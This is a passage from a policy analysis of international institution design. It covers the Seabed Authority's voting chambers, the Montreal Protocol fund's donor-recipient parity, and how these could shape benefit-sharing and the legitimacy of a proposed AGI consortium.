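| C | 4 | Major exporters from mines on land, at least two of them developing states | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa |
| D | 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked states | Bangladesh, Brazil, Jamaica, Lesotho, Nauru, Uganda |
| E | 18 | States elected to balance the regions | Norway, Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom and 14 developing states |

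Each Council member had one vote, and the majority required depended on the subject. Some decisions needed two-thirds of those voting, or 24 states if all 36 took part. Others, including most decisions about controlling the miners, needed three-quarters, or 27. Rules for mining and for sharing the proceeds needed consensus, so any member could block them with a formal objection.

The economic terms went further than the voting rules. The Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise, and member states would have to finance its first mine. Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology if it could not buy an equivalent on the open market. The Authority would also limit seabed production to protect countries with mines on land.

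Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the whole system. If the conference had not reached agreement after five years, three-quarters of the member states could adopt amendments, which would bind every member once three-quarters had ratified them. The Reagan administration objected strongly to this clause because it could have bound the United States to a change the Senate had not approved.

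The United States voted against the Convention in 1982, and Britain and West Germany declined to sign it. In 1984 the United States agreed with seven allies (Belgium, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and West Germany) to keep their mining claims from overlapping. By November 1993, 60 states, almost all of them developing countries, had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later.

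### What the 1994 Agreement changed

The UN Secretary-General had begun informal talks in 1990 to bring the industrial states in. They led to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides the Convention wherever the two conflict. No state voted against it. Its main changes were these:

- Consensus: as a general rule, every body in the Authority tries to agree without a vote.
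- Council votes: if that fails, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of those voting, and a majority in any one chamber can stop it. Matters that already required consensus still do.
- Chambers: groups A, B and C each form a chamber of four states. The developing states in groups D and E together form a single chamber.
- Largest economy: the state with the largest economy on the day the Convention took effect can have a seat in Group A if it wants one.
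- Assembly: it sets general policy "in collaboration with the Council". On budgets, and on anything the Council also deals with, it can accept the Council's recommendation or send it back.
- Finance Committee: its 15 members must include the five largest contributors, and they decide matters of substance by consensus. The Assembly and the Council must base decisions that involve money on the Committee's recommendations.
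- Technology: the Enterprise and developing states must try to buy it on the open market. If they can't, the Authority may ask miners to help but cannot compel them.
- The Enterprise: it has to start with joint ventures, and no state has to finance its mines.
- Production and amendments: the production limits disappear, and so does the review conference. Every amendment to the seabed rules now needs consensus in the Council.

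The clause on the largest economy was written for the United States, which held that rank on 16 November 1994 and would keep its claim to the seat even if China overtook it. Italy has held the seat in its place and, according to a footnote in the Authority's list, would give it up if the United States joined.

The Assembly lost the most power in 1994. Many questions require one body to propose and another to decide, and the 1994 Agreement strengthened this feature considerably (Wolfrum 1995). The Assembly can therefore reject any proposed budget but cannot write its own. It elects the Council, but groups A to D each nominate only as many candidates as they have seats, so it has no real choice about who represents the investors. It still chooses the Secretary-General from the candidates the Council proposes. In 2024 it replaced the incumbent, Michael Lodge, with Leticia Carvalho of Brazil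 by 79 votes to 34.

The Finance Committee must include at least one member from each of groups A to D as well as the large contributors, so an expert from Lesotho or Jamaica could also block a recommendation. The large contributors have guaranteed seats until the Authority can fund itself, which it can't do yet.

### Three states or eleven

Developing states hold 24 of the Council's 36 seats in 2026, if Singapore and Costa Rica count as developing. Twenty of them are in groups D and E, and the other four are China, India, Chile and South Africa. Together they have exactly two-thirds of the votes, so without the chambers they could pass an ordinary decision against all 12 other members.

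Groups A, B and C of the Council are chambers of four states each, and three states in any one of them can block a decision that the other 33 Council members support. The developing states' chamber has 20 members, so it takes 11 of them to block a decision.

Even without the chamber rule, any 13 states could block a decision by denying it a two-thirds majority. The rule lets developing states block with only two fewer votes than that, but the largest investors with ten fewer. Parity between donors and recipients, as in the Montreal Protocol's fund, would have treated the two sides more evenly.

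The table shows how many states it takes to stop each kind of decision if all 36 vote, using the 2026 membership.

| Decision | 1982 rules | 1994 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting rules for mining or sharing benefits | Any 1 | Any 1 |
| Most other matters of substance | 10 or 13, depending on the subject | 3 in Group A, B or C; 11 in the developing states' chamber; or any 13 |
| Rejecting a mine that the expert commission recommends | Any 1, apart from the state behind the application | 2 in Group A, B or C; 10 in the developing states' chamber; or any 13 |

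The last row shows that the Council can now reject a recommended mine slightly more easily than under the 1982 rules, so developing states did not lose on every point. Rejection used to require consensus, which meant a single friendly government could save a mine. It now takes two-thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber, which is still very difficult. If the Council does not act within 60 days, the mine is normally approved.

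On mining rules, Lesotho has as much power as Germany, since either can object. But the Agreement also limits this power by letting a state whose company wants to mine demand that the Council finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application even without the rules. Lawyers disagree about whether it could still refuse. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, made this demand in 2021, and the Council missed the deadline in July 2023.

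Rich countries don't control all the small chambers, either. Group C must contain at least two developing states, so industrial states can never have three votes there on their own. Any three members of Group A in 2026 would include China or Russia. Only in Group B could three industrial states, France, Germany and South Korea, block a decision by themselves.

The reserved seat would not give the United States a general veto either. If the United States replaced Italy, it would need two of China, Japan and Russia to join it in blocking an ordinary decision. It could block a decision alone only where the rules require consensus, but consensus is required for mining rules, benefit-sharing and amendments, which are probably the decisions it would care about most.

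A decision passes unless a majority in one of the chambers opposes it, so a group that is unhappy but abstains does not block it. Forethought describes the chambers slightly inaccurately, as blocs that must all vote in favour.

### Who joined

The Agreement's conditions for entry into force show that its drafters were trying to attract developed countries involved in seabed exploration. Forty states had to accept the Agreement, including at least seven already involved in exploring the seabed, and five of those seven had to be developed countries.

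The 1994 changes persuaded most of the holdouts to join. Germany and Australia joined the Convention in October 1994, Italy in 1995, France and Japan in 1996, and Britain in 1997. By the end of 1998, all seven of America's partners in the 1984 arrangement were members of the Authority. Membership had reached 172 by the summer of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026).

African states have kept a fair share of the Council's seats. They make up 48 of the 171 member countries (the European Union is also a member), and the regional groups have agreed to allocate them ten Council seats, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Election to fill vacancies in the Council* (2026). That is 28 per cent of both the countries and the seats. Every fourth year they give up one of the ten seats and may instead send a delegate who can speak but not vote. Kenya is due to join the Council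 in January 2027 for three years.

The United States signed the Agreement in July 1994 and was a provisional member of the Authority until November 1998, when provisional membership expired. President Clinton had sent the Convention and the Agreement to the Senate, whose foreign relations committee approved them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on them. Although the United States is the leading state, it now attends the Authority as an observer and has no vote.

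Forethought tentatively suggests that the Authority lost US participation because it would not agree to weighted voting. This seems doubtful, because the US government signed a text without weighted voting, and presidents of both parties then asked the Senate to approve it. Senate opponents objected more broadly to letting an international body regulate American companies and collect money from them. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to deny the treaty the two-thirds majority it needs. Extra votes for the United States might have persuaded a few of them but would not have met their main objection.

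### American licences for the international seabed

Congress passed its own seabed mining law in 1980 as a temporary measure while the Convention was being negotiated. The law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American citizens and companies to explore and mine beyond national jurisdiction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up the permits. In January 2026 NOAA began letting a company apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

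The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day. It wants to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA’s Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026) puts the resource there at 619 million tonnes of wet nodules. The firm is asking Washington for permission to mine some of the seabed that its subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga have been exploring under contracts with the Authority.

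NOAA had not issued a mining permit by early November 2026, and reports differ on when it might. The Metals Company expects a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December, according to a Reuters report in Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). But in August the company had listed certification, an environmental review and public comment as remaining steps. *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, by the industry blogger amandavandyke, reports that a NOAA official promised to certify the first mining application within two months and issue the first permit within twelve. The December decision may therefore be only the certification.

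A second application, for exploration only, is further along. It covers about 122,000 square kilometres, and NOAA certified it in May, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes Notice of Intent in the Federal Register* (2026). Conservation groups have sued over the certification, arguing that NOAA withheld the relevant documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

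The United States argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, which a state gives up only by joining a treaty. The usual reply is that nearly every other state has accepted the Authority's control, so it may now be customary law that binds everyone. Legal 500 says only that unilateral mining "arguably" violates such law. Kenya could use the American argument against an AGI consortium's training limit, since it would not have signed the consortium's treaty. But the consortium could cut off Kenya's supply of chips, while the Authority has nothing comparable to withhold from the United States.

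### How the Authority has responded

Members have agreed on the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining much more readily than on how to act on it. At the 2026 talks they supported that right unanimously, according to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*. They also discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, for an advisory opinion on mining outside the Convention.

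The request was due to come before the Assembly in July, according to *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that is very hostile to the American plans. The Assembly apparently didn't approve it. The campaign group WWF told dpa-AFX that, besides the budget, members made only one major decision, to give mining companies provisional observer status.

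The mining rules are not finished either. IISD's *ISA Council to engage in intersessional work on deep sea mining code* reports that the Council completed a second reading in July 2025 with much of the text still in dispute. Early in 2026 the Council discussed 29 of the 32 outstanding issues, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations*, but the July session ended without a text. More than 45 states now want a moratorium until scientists understand the damage mining might do.

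Developing states are on both sides of that argument. Brazil and Mexico oppose mining for now, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), while Nauru sponsors a company that wants to start mining. In 2026 all three sit in the same chamber, where it would take 11 votes to block a decision.

In July the Council also extended the exploration contract of The Metals Company's subsidiary in Nauru. Greenpeace, in Ekolist.cz's *Greenpeace*, called this a reward for a firm openly disregarding international law. But the Council may have had less choice than that implies, because the 1994 Agreement requires it to grant an extension if the contractor has tried in good faith to meet its obligations but was delayed by causes beyond its control. The missing rules are an obvious cause. The Council could have refused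 only if it found that the subsidiary had not acted in good faith, perhaps because of what its parent was doing in Washington.

The Convention gives individual members some tools that don't depend on a Council vote. They must not recognise anyone's rights to minerals taken outside the Authority's system, so Japan, for example, might have to keep American-licensed nodules out of its smelters. They must also make sure that companies with their nationality follow the rules, which is awkward for Canada. Legal 500 warns companies that other countries' domestic laws create a real legal risk. The size of that risk will depend on whether those governments want a quarrel with the United States.

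A quarter of the Assembly's members can also require it to seek an advisory opinion on whether a proposal before it is consistent with the Convention. The Assembly cannot vote on the proposal until it receives the opinion or sets a later date for the vote. A request takes 43 of the 172 members, fewer than support a moratorium. The opinion could settle whether the Authority may impose a moratorium, but it would not stop a ship with an American permit.

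### A rescue or a bad trade

The evidence on membership favours the view that the 1994 changes rescued the Authority. The 1984 arrangement shows that the rich states had a working alternative and were prepared to use it. Without the 1994 changes, developing states might have held a commanding vote in an organisation with little money and no mining technology. Australia's representative predicted in the UN General Assembly's *100th Meeting* (1994) that the Agreement would create the conditions for universal participation, and he was largely right, except about the United States.

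Developing states may not have had to give up so much. Rich countries also wanted the rest of the Convention, which protects shipping routes and gives coastal states control of waters up to 200 nautical miles out. Metal prices were low in the early 1990s and commercial mining looked distant, so industrial states had less at stake in the seabed rules than they had expected in 1982. They might have accepted terms somewhat better for developing states. But the same conditions gave developing states such as Zambia less reason to fight for votes over an industry that didn't yet exist.

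The argument that the 1994 changes were a bad trade for developing states rests on which powers they kept and which they lost. They can still block mining rules and most Council decisions, but they lost the power to rewrite the system by a three-quarters majority, along with the technology, the financed mine and the production limits. Nobody has yet mined commercially under the Authority, so the harm from these concessions remains hypothetical, but it could become real if seabed nickel and cobalt begin to undercut mines in Africa.

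The United States stayed out under both sets of voting rules, so neither could bind it, but the dilution left it more isolated. The seven allies that had a seabed arrangement with it in 1984 all belong, as of 2026, to the Authority, whose members unanimously support its exclusive right to regulate. If the American permits lead to mining, whether those seven refuse the minerals will be a better test of the bargain than the voting rules.

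Developing states could have negotiated more carefully over when the weaker rules took effect. The rules applied from November 1994 whether or not the United States ratified, so the Senate could delay without losing anything. The reserved seat was better designed, because the other members give up almost nothing until the United States claims it. If an AGI consortium gave non-members their own chamber and the United States later demanded a weaker one, the founders could follow that model by postponing the change until the United States ratified the treaty and cancelling it if the United States withdrew.

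## The Montreal Protocol fund: equal seats for donors and recipients

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund divides power more evenly than the Seabed Authority's Council does. Its Executive Committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, and neither group can approve a project without the other.

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1990 its parties set up the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra costs developing countries face in giving up these chemicals. By its own description, the Fund makes grants to close or convert factories, train technicians and customs officers, and run national ozone offices.

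Governments have long argued about whether recipients of money should help control it. Donors may fear that recipients will approve one another's projects too easily, while recipients may fear that donors will attach unrelated conditions or stop paying once they have what they wanted. Kenya would have good reason to share the recipients' fear if it relied on a dividend from an AGI consortium.

### Why India and China held out

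The 1987 treaty gave most developing countries ten extra years to comply, but promised them no particular sum of money. India and China stayed out. They had done little of the damage to the ozone layer, and many of their people were about to buy their first refrigerator. Both countries could make CFCs cheaply at home, while many substitutes sold for five to ten times the price, as DeSombre notes in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000).

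The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, but this was a weak threat against two countries with their own factories and enormous home markets. Widespread use of CFC refrigerators in those two countries could have offset much of the rich countries' cuts.

In London in June 1990, the parties agreed on a fund of $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if other countries, chiefly India and China, joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* (Zhao 2002) concludes that access to the Fund was a major reason for China's ratification. *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano) also gives the Fund a key role, but adds that China wanted to look like a responsible power and that its environmental agency wanted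 more authority.

The United States at first opposed a new fund and preferred to use the World Bank, where votes depend largely on money. Developing countries wanted a body that answered to all the treaty's parties. As a compromise, the World Bank became one of four agencies that carry out the fund's projects, and a committee with equal seats for donors and recipients oversees them.

Donors kept a collective veto and the sums were small, so they gave up less than equal seats might suggest. DeSombre points out that much of the money goes back to companies in rich countries, which sell the equipment, chemicals and expertise. The US government still worried about setting a precedent, and the negotiators wrote into the treaty that the Fund would not prejudice arrangements for other environmental problems. A 1999 article, *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, nevertheless called the equal voting powers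 "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations".

The London meeting also changed the voting rule for tightening limits on chemicals already in the treaty, a change DeSombre thinks scholars have neglected. Until then, tightening a limit had required the votes of two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of the world's consumption of these chemicals. The new rule replaced the consumption test with a requirement for a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing ones. A tighter limit binds every party after six months, including those that voted against it.

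The fund's equal seats are a close precedent for giving outsiders a say over a training limit. The parties still acted quickly. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and the parties later required them to phase out those CFCs completely by 1996. But developing countries had later deadlines, so they had less reason to resist than they might have with a training limit that applied to them immediately.

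### Ten votes, with four from each side

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, the Committee decides by consensus whenever it can. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority of the developing members and a majority of the others. The table applies this rule to a vote by all 14 members, calling the developing members recipients and the others donors.

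| Donors in favour | Recipients in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails: no majority of recipients |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | Fails: no majority of donors |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails: short of two-thirds |

A project therefore needs ten votes, with at least four from each group. Four members of the same group can block it, and so can any five members. The United States has historically paid the most, but it has one vote when it sits on the Committee and needs three other donors to stop a project. China, the largest recipient in the 1990s, would need three other recipients to do so.

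Each group chooses its own members, and the annual meeting of all the parties endorses them. Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean each get two of the developing countries' seven seats. The seventh rotates among those regions and Eastern Europe and Central Asia. The chair alternates between the two groups every year, and the Fund pays for members from developing countries to attend.

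Small countries and countries without a clear regional group also get seats on the Committee. Lesotho's delegate was vice-chair in 2025, and Lesotho is a member again in 2026 alongside Brazil and India, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/19*. Kazakhstan, which for decades had no regional group at the IAEA, has a seat in the donor group.

The Committee decides how to spend the money, but all the parties together set the budget. If they can't agree, they vote by the same double majority, so recipients can't increase the budget on their own.

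### What the money bought

By the end of 2014, the Fund had put about $3.2 billion into projects and other support. According to IGSD's *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund* (2014), the projects had cut ozone-depleting substances by roughly 459,000 tons, weighted by the damage each substance does. The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of these substances worldwide.

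The Fund doesn't deserve all the credit for that. Figures in Down To Earth's *The road ahead* show that consumption fell by about three-quarters between 1986 and 1995, when the Fund had just started work. Rich countries made most of those early cuts at their own expense.

China's record is better evidence. Zhao finds that China met its targets to freeze CFCs by 1999 and halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, by 2002. She credits a switch from paying for one factory at a time, which left loopholes, to paying for a whole industry to convert, which closed most of them.

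The Fund has since moved on to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals but warm the climate. It has approved first-stage plans in 91 countries at a cost of $174.5 million, and HFC production and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). That fall may partly reflect inflated use beforehand, because most developing countries' limits depend on how much they used in 2020–2022, which gave them a reason to use more in those years.

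The Committee has apparently never taken a formal vote. The rule still matters because members negotiate knowing that any four from one side could block a decision, but the lack of votes makes the effect of parity hard to measure.

There is some evidence that recipients, who held half the seats, didn't approve everything. DeSombre reports that at its third meeting the Committee rejected all the agencies' proposed work programmes because they were confusing and overlapped. The agencies were shocked, and coordinated better afterwards. The Committee then left more and more of the checking to the Fund's staff, who sent weak proposals back before members saw them.

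Indian critics thought the Fund was too strict. In the 1990s it refused two Indian projects worth $1.2 million because it would not pay to replace imports, according to Down To Earth's *Squabbles thwart Third World projects*. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* criticised slow, centralised decisions. It put India's total cost at $1.6 billion, of which the Fund had approved about $24 million, or 1.5 per cent, in four years. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because India had many years left to comply and the Fund covers only costs that the Committee agrees are extra. However, four donors can block that agreement.

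The largest disputes are about how much money the Fund should get in total. Donors and recipients at first disagreed widely even on what a study of the Fund's needs should cover, according to the campaign group EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*. IISD reported that the parties gave the Fund $540 million for 2021–2023, including $475 million in new contributions. The parties raised this to a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

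In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, so the package covers between 41 and 57 per cent of it. The Ozone Secretariat calls the support "adequate", while EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it fell short. New contributions are about a quarter lower than in 2021–2023. Equal seats on the Committee did not prevent that fall, although donors could reasonably ask why a fund with $335 million unspent needed much more.

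### Parity or an easy task?

DeSombre doubts that the ozone treaty is a good model for other problems. The chemicals were specific and man-made, the scientific uncertainty was relatively easy to resolve, and companies such as DuPont stood to profit from selling substitutes. Scientists can also check governments' claims by sampling the air. At the November meeting, the parties discussed a persistent gap between countries' reported emissions of the gas HFC-23 and the amount scientists detect.

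The Green Climate Fund also splits its board equally between donors and recipients, with 12 seats each, but it has to finance everything from solar power to flood defences, and governments disagree about what counts. Ferrey (2013) describes a bitter dispute over who should run climate money, in which donors and recipients backed rival organisations. In July 2018 the fund's board spent a meeting arguing over procedure and approved no projects. At the time it could decide only by consensus, and the following year it adopted a voting rule for when consensus failed.

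The Global Environment Facility also has a broad task, which includes climate, biodiversity and pollution. Developing countries have 16 of the 32 seats on its Council. If consensus fails, a decision needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries and of donors who gave 60 per cent of the money, so recipients and donors can each block it.

Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, has a much narrower aim. Donor and recipient governments have long held five seats each on its board, and the rest go to UN agencies, vaccine makers, independent experts and others. Gavi has helped immunise more than a billion children, although recipient governments hold fewer than a fifth of the seats.

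Narrow tasks seem to explain the funds' results better than parity does, though four funds are too few to be sure. The Green Climate Fund stalled despite having equal seats, and Gavi did well without giving recipients half the power. Parity probably mattered more at the start, when India and China were deciding whether to join the Montreal Protocol.

### A parity committee for AGI benefits

A parity committee might be well suited to paying out a fixed share of AGI profits, because the task is narrow. Under Forethought's plan, the members alone decide whether Kenya remains in good standing and so receives a dividend from the reserved 10 per cent of the equity.

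Suppose a committee of seven member and seven non-member delegates took over that decision and used the Fund's voting rule. The wording of the question would decide which side could block the other. If Kenya needed a vote every year to confirm its good standing, four member delegates could cut it off by refusing. If it kept its standing until the committee voted to remove it, any four non-member delegates could protect it. To give Kenya that protection, the treaty would need to say that payments continue unless the committee stops them. The Multilateral Fund has the opposite default, because a project gets no money until the Committee approves it.

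| Decision | Forethought's draft | With a parity committee |
|---|---|---|
| Has Kenya lost its good standing? | Two-thirds of the members' votes | Ten of 14 delegates, including four from each side |
| How do states divide the 10 per cent? | A formula that the members can amend | The same formula, with changes needing both sides |
| How large are the profits? | The members decide | The members decide, unless the committee appoints the auditors |
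| When does the project train, deploy or release a model? | The members decide | No change |
| Who can buy frontier chips? | Members only | No change |

Non-members might not always protect one another, because Forethought's formula divides a state's share among the others when it loses its good standing. If the project made $1 trillion a year and Kenya's delegate were on the committee judging India, a verdict against India would raise Kenya's annual dividend from about $660 million to $755 million. The consortium could remove this incentive by holding India's share in a separate account until India complied again.

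The members' best objection is that four friendly governments could shield a country that had broken the training limit. Zhao advised that environmental funds make continued payments depend on evidence of compliance, and a parity committee might ignore that evidence. The members could reduce this danger by keeping the power to suspend trade in dangerous technology and giving the committee control only over the money. If the committee then wrongly cleared a country, that country would keep its dividend, but the members could still cut off its supply of chips.

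Control over the reserve would also be worth little if the members controlled the accounts. Suppose the project earned $1 trillion and put $900 billion into its next training run before declaring a profit. Kenya's $660 million would shrink to $66 million even if it remained in good standing. The treaty would have to calculate profit before subtracting reinvestment, or give non-members a share of revenue instead. It would also have to require the consent of both groups to abolish the committee.

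A more limited version would equalise votes instead of seats. According to Forethought's survey of voting rules, the World Bank's investment-insurance agency, MIGA, gives out extra "parity votes" so that developed and developing countries have equal totals. A consortium could do this only for decisions about benefits and keep the 52 per cent American vote for everything else.

### What Kenya could withhold

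India and China got good terms in 1990 because the other parties feared they would build more CFC factories. The technology was decades old, and nobody could stop them. China could make a similar threat to an AGI consortium, but most other states outside it could not, because the members would control the chips.

The 1990 amendments also let developing countries keep this bargaining power after they joined. The parties recognised that these countries' compliance would depend on the money and technology they received. A country that can't comply because it has received too little help may notify the Ozone Secretariat, and the non-compliance procedure then can't be used against it until the parties have considered its case.

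An AGI treaty could copy this without letting anyone exceed the training limit. If the dividend stopped, non-members could suspend their help with enforcement, such as inspecting data centres or blocking the resale of chips. One small country's refusal would have little effect, but a clause that let all of them suspend it together might give Lesotho some of the bargaining power that Malaysia gets from its data centres.

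The consortium might also stop needing outsiders' help once it had AGI, so outsiders would be safer if it paid some of the money in advance. On a $200 billion project, a 10 per cent deposit would be $20 billion. A trustee outside the member countries could hold the deposit, and a parity committee could spend it. The deposit would be almost 29 times what the Multilateral Fund will have for 2027–2029, and the founders would have to raise it before they had earned anything from AGI.

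## Whether leaving states out costs the consortium its legitimacy

A parity committee and a deposit could protect Kenya's money, but Kenya might still ask what right nine other governments had to limit its AI training. That question is about the consortium's normative legitimacy, meaning its right to rule. Its perceived legitimacy depends on whether Kenyans believe it has that right. A consortium could have either kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, generous dividends might win people over even if the consortium had no right to set the limit.

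Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define ruling as making rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience, rewarding obedience, or both. Forethought's consortium would use both penalties and rewards, but by this definition it would rule outsiders even if it used only the dividend.

Forethought admits that its founding group is unjust, but the group could still be legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane argue that legitimacy has to be less demanding than justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and because progress towards it needs working institutions.

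### A say for everyone affected

A fishing quota binds only the fishermen of the country that sets it, but it affects everyone who fishes the same waters. The political philosopher Robert Goodin thinks those affected should have a say too, according to a 2021 blog summary of his *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. A consortium that only built AGI would affect outsiders without binding them. A call-centre worker in Nairobi might lose her job as a result, for example. If the consortium also banned frontier training elsewhere, it would also bind Kenya.

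The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Indian universities might have to abandon their plans if the consortium lowered its limit from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP, but they would lose nothing if it rejected the cut. Nobody could list the voters until the vote was over. Goodin therefore includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he accepts that this leads to a single worldwide democracy in which everyone can vote on everything. He argues that including people with no stake does no harm, because they would vote at random and make no difference to the result. That seems too optimistic about governments, which can trade a vote they don't care about for something they want.

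*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, agrees that Goodin's version is the only coherent one but objects that it can no longer settle who belongs in which electorate, which was its original purpose. Under it, Kenya would have much the same claim to vote on American interest rates as on AGI. The critique also points out that if people get a say because of their interests, their votes needn't be equal. Malaysia, with its data centres, might deserve more votes on enforcement than Lesotho. But this would not justify Forethought's weights, which depend on how much a country has invested, not on how much it stands to lose.

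Goodin doesn't expect a global electorate soon, and thinks pursuing one may even be undesirable while people care so little about foreigners. According to the blog summary, he suggests, as a second best, a globally agreed body of law under which those affected would receive compensation. Forethought's dividend looks similar, but the members would decide how much to pay and who had forfeited it.

### A say for everyone who has to obey

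A narrower principle gives a vote on a rule only to those subject to it. Kenya would then have no claim to vote on which products the consortium sold, but a strong claim to vote on the training limit.

It is hard to decide what counts as being subject to a rule. For Goodin, a law binds you if it applies to you and changes your options, usually with some force behind it. The training limit seems to meet this definition. A defender could reply that the members are only choosing whom to trade with, as any country may. That is a good answer when one country declines to sell one product, but a much weaker one when a group that controls the supply of advanced chips withholds all AI-related trade to make another country obey.

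Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties with even the best account of being subject to a law. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the broader all-affected principle. This would preserve Kenya's claim to vote on the limit but reopen the question of who else should vote.

Another reply is that nobody needs permission to stop a disaster. If a training run in Lagos threatened the world, the members might be right to stop it whatever Nigeria had signed. But Buchanan and Keohane distinguish being morally permitted to act from having authority, which gives others a reason to comply even with a rule they think mistaken. Suppose Nigeria wanted to train a weather model with 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP and could show that it was harmless. Nigeria would then have no reason to stop on grounds of danger. The consortium could still expect Nigeria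 to keep to the limit only if it had authority over Nigeria, and leaving Nigeria out puts that authority in doubt.

### The consent of states

Under the traditional standard in international law, a treaty binds only the states that agree to it, so the limit would not bind Kenya unless Kenya signed. MAGIC does better than Forethought's plan on this test because it invites every country to sign, but Buchanan and Keohane doubt that such consent would mean much. They argue that weak states hardly join the World Trade Organization voluntarily, since staying out would hurt them so much. The same is true of MAGIC, because it would cut off any country that refused to sign.

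They also reject the idea that every state must consent. Many governments abuse their own people, so their consent cannot make an institution legitimate, and requiring unanimity would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They argue that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from the same states dominating inside them, which is their answer to the argument that a veto protects weak countries from strong ones.

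### A standard built for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane think that global democracy is out of reach, because the world has no shared political community or institutions to support it. They propose several tests of legitimacy instead. The more tests an institution passes, and the more fully it passes them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

One test is the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. Forethought's consortium would do badly on this test at the start. All nine founders are among the 87 democracies that V-Dem counts, which leaves 78 outside, including Brazil, France and South Africa. Buchanan and Keohane allow for exceptions. If a body existed to prevent unjust wars, an objection from a democracy fighting one would hardly matter. Similarly, an objection from a democracy that wanted to run a dangerous training project might not count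 for much. But such exceptions can justify ignoring only a few objectors, so they don't excuse failing to ask 78 governments for their consent.

The institution must also not persistently violate the least controversial human rights, including physical security and subsistence. An embargo on AI-related trade could fail this test if AI came to design most medicines and manage most harvests, so the consortium would need to exempt necessities. It would also have to keep its promises and follow its own procedures, for instance by paying the dividend on time.

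The remaining requirements concern information. An institution should give public reasons for its most important policies early enough for outsiders to respond, and let them challenge its goals and how it is held accountable. Many national regulators publish draft rules and invite comments, and Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting this procedure. The consortium might publish a proposed limit with its safety evidence, allow 60 days for comments and answer the main objections before voting.

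If an institution keeps refusing to share such information, they would presume it illegitimate, much as a buyer would distrust a seller who won't let a mechanic inspect a used car. Keeping model weights secret is an obvious reason to override the presumption in favour of openness. But the ban would also prevent outside scientists from training a model above the limit to check the consortium's claims about how dangerous such models are. They could check those claims only if the consortium gave some of them access to its own models.

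The table shows roughly what each standard would require.

| Standard | If the consortium only builds AGI | If it also bans frontier training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All affected (Goodin) | A vote for nearly everyone or, failing that, compensation | The same |
| All subjected | Nothing | A vote on the limit and its enforcement |
| State consent | Nothing | No limit on a state that has not agreed to it |
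| Buchanan and Keohane | Little, because it would not be ruling outsiders | Consent of most democracies, respect for basic rights, public reasons and a hearing |

Buchanan and Keohane say that legitimacy does not, for now, require participation by everyone affected. This supports starting with a small founding group, but they had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, whose major actions need the consent of states and which don't try to monopolise force. If the first AGI project became a de facto world government, as Forethought fears, it would be much more like a state, which people now expect to be democratic. Giving outsiders a hearing might therefore be enough while the consortium was weak, but they would have a claim to votes by the time it had AGI.

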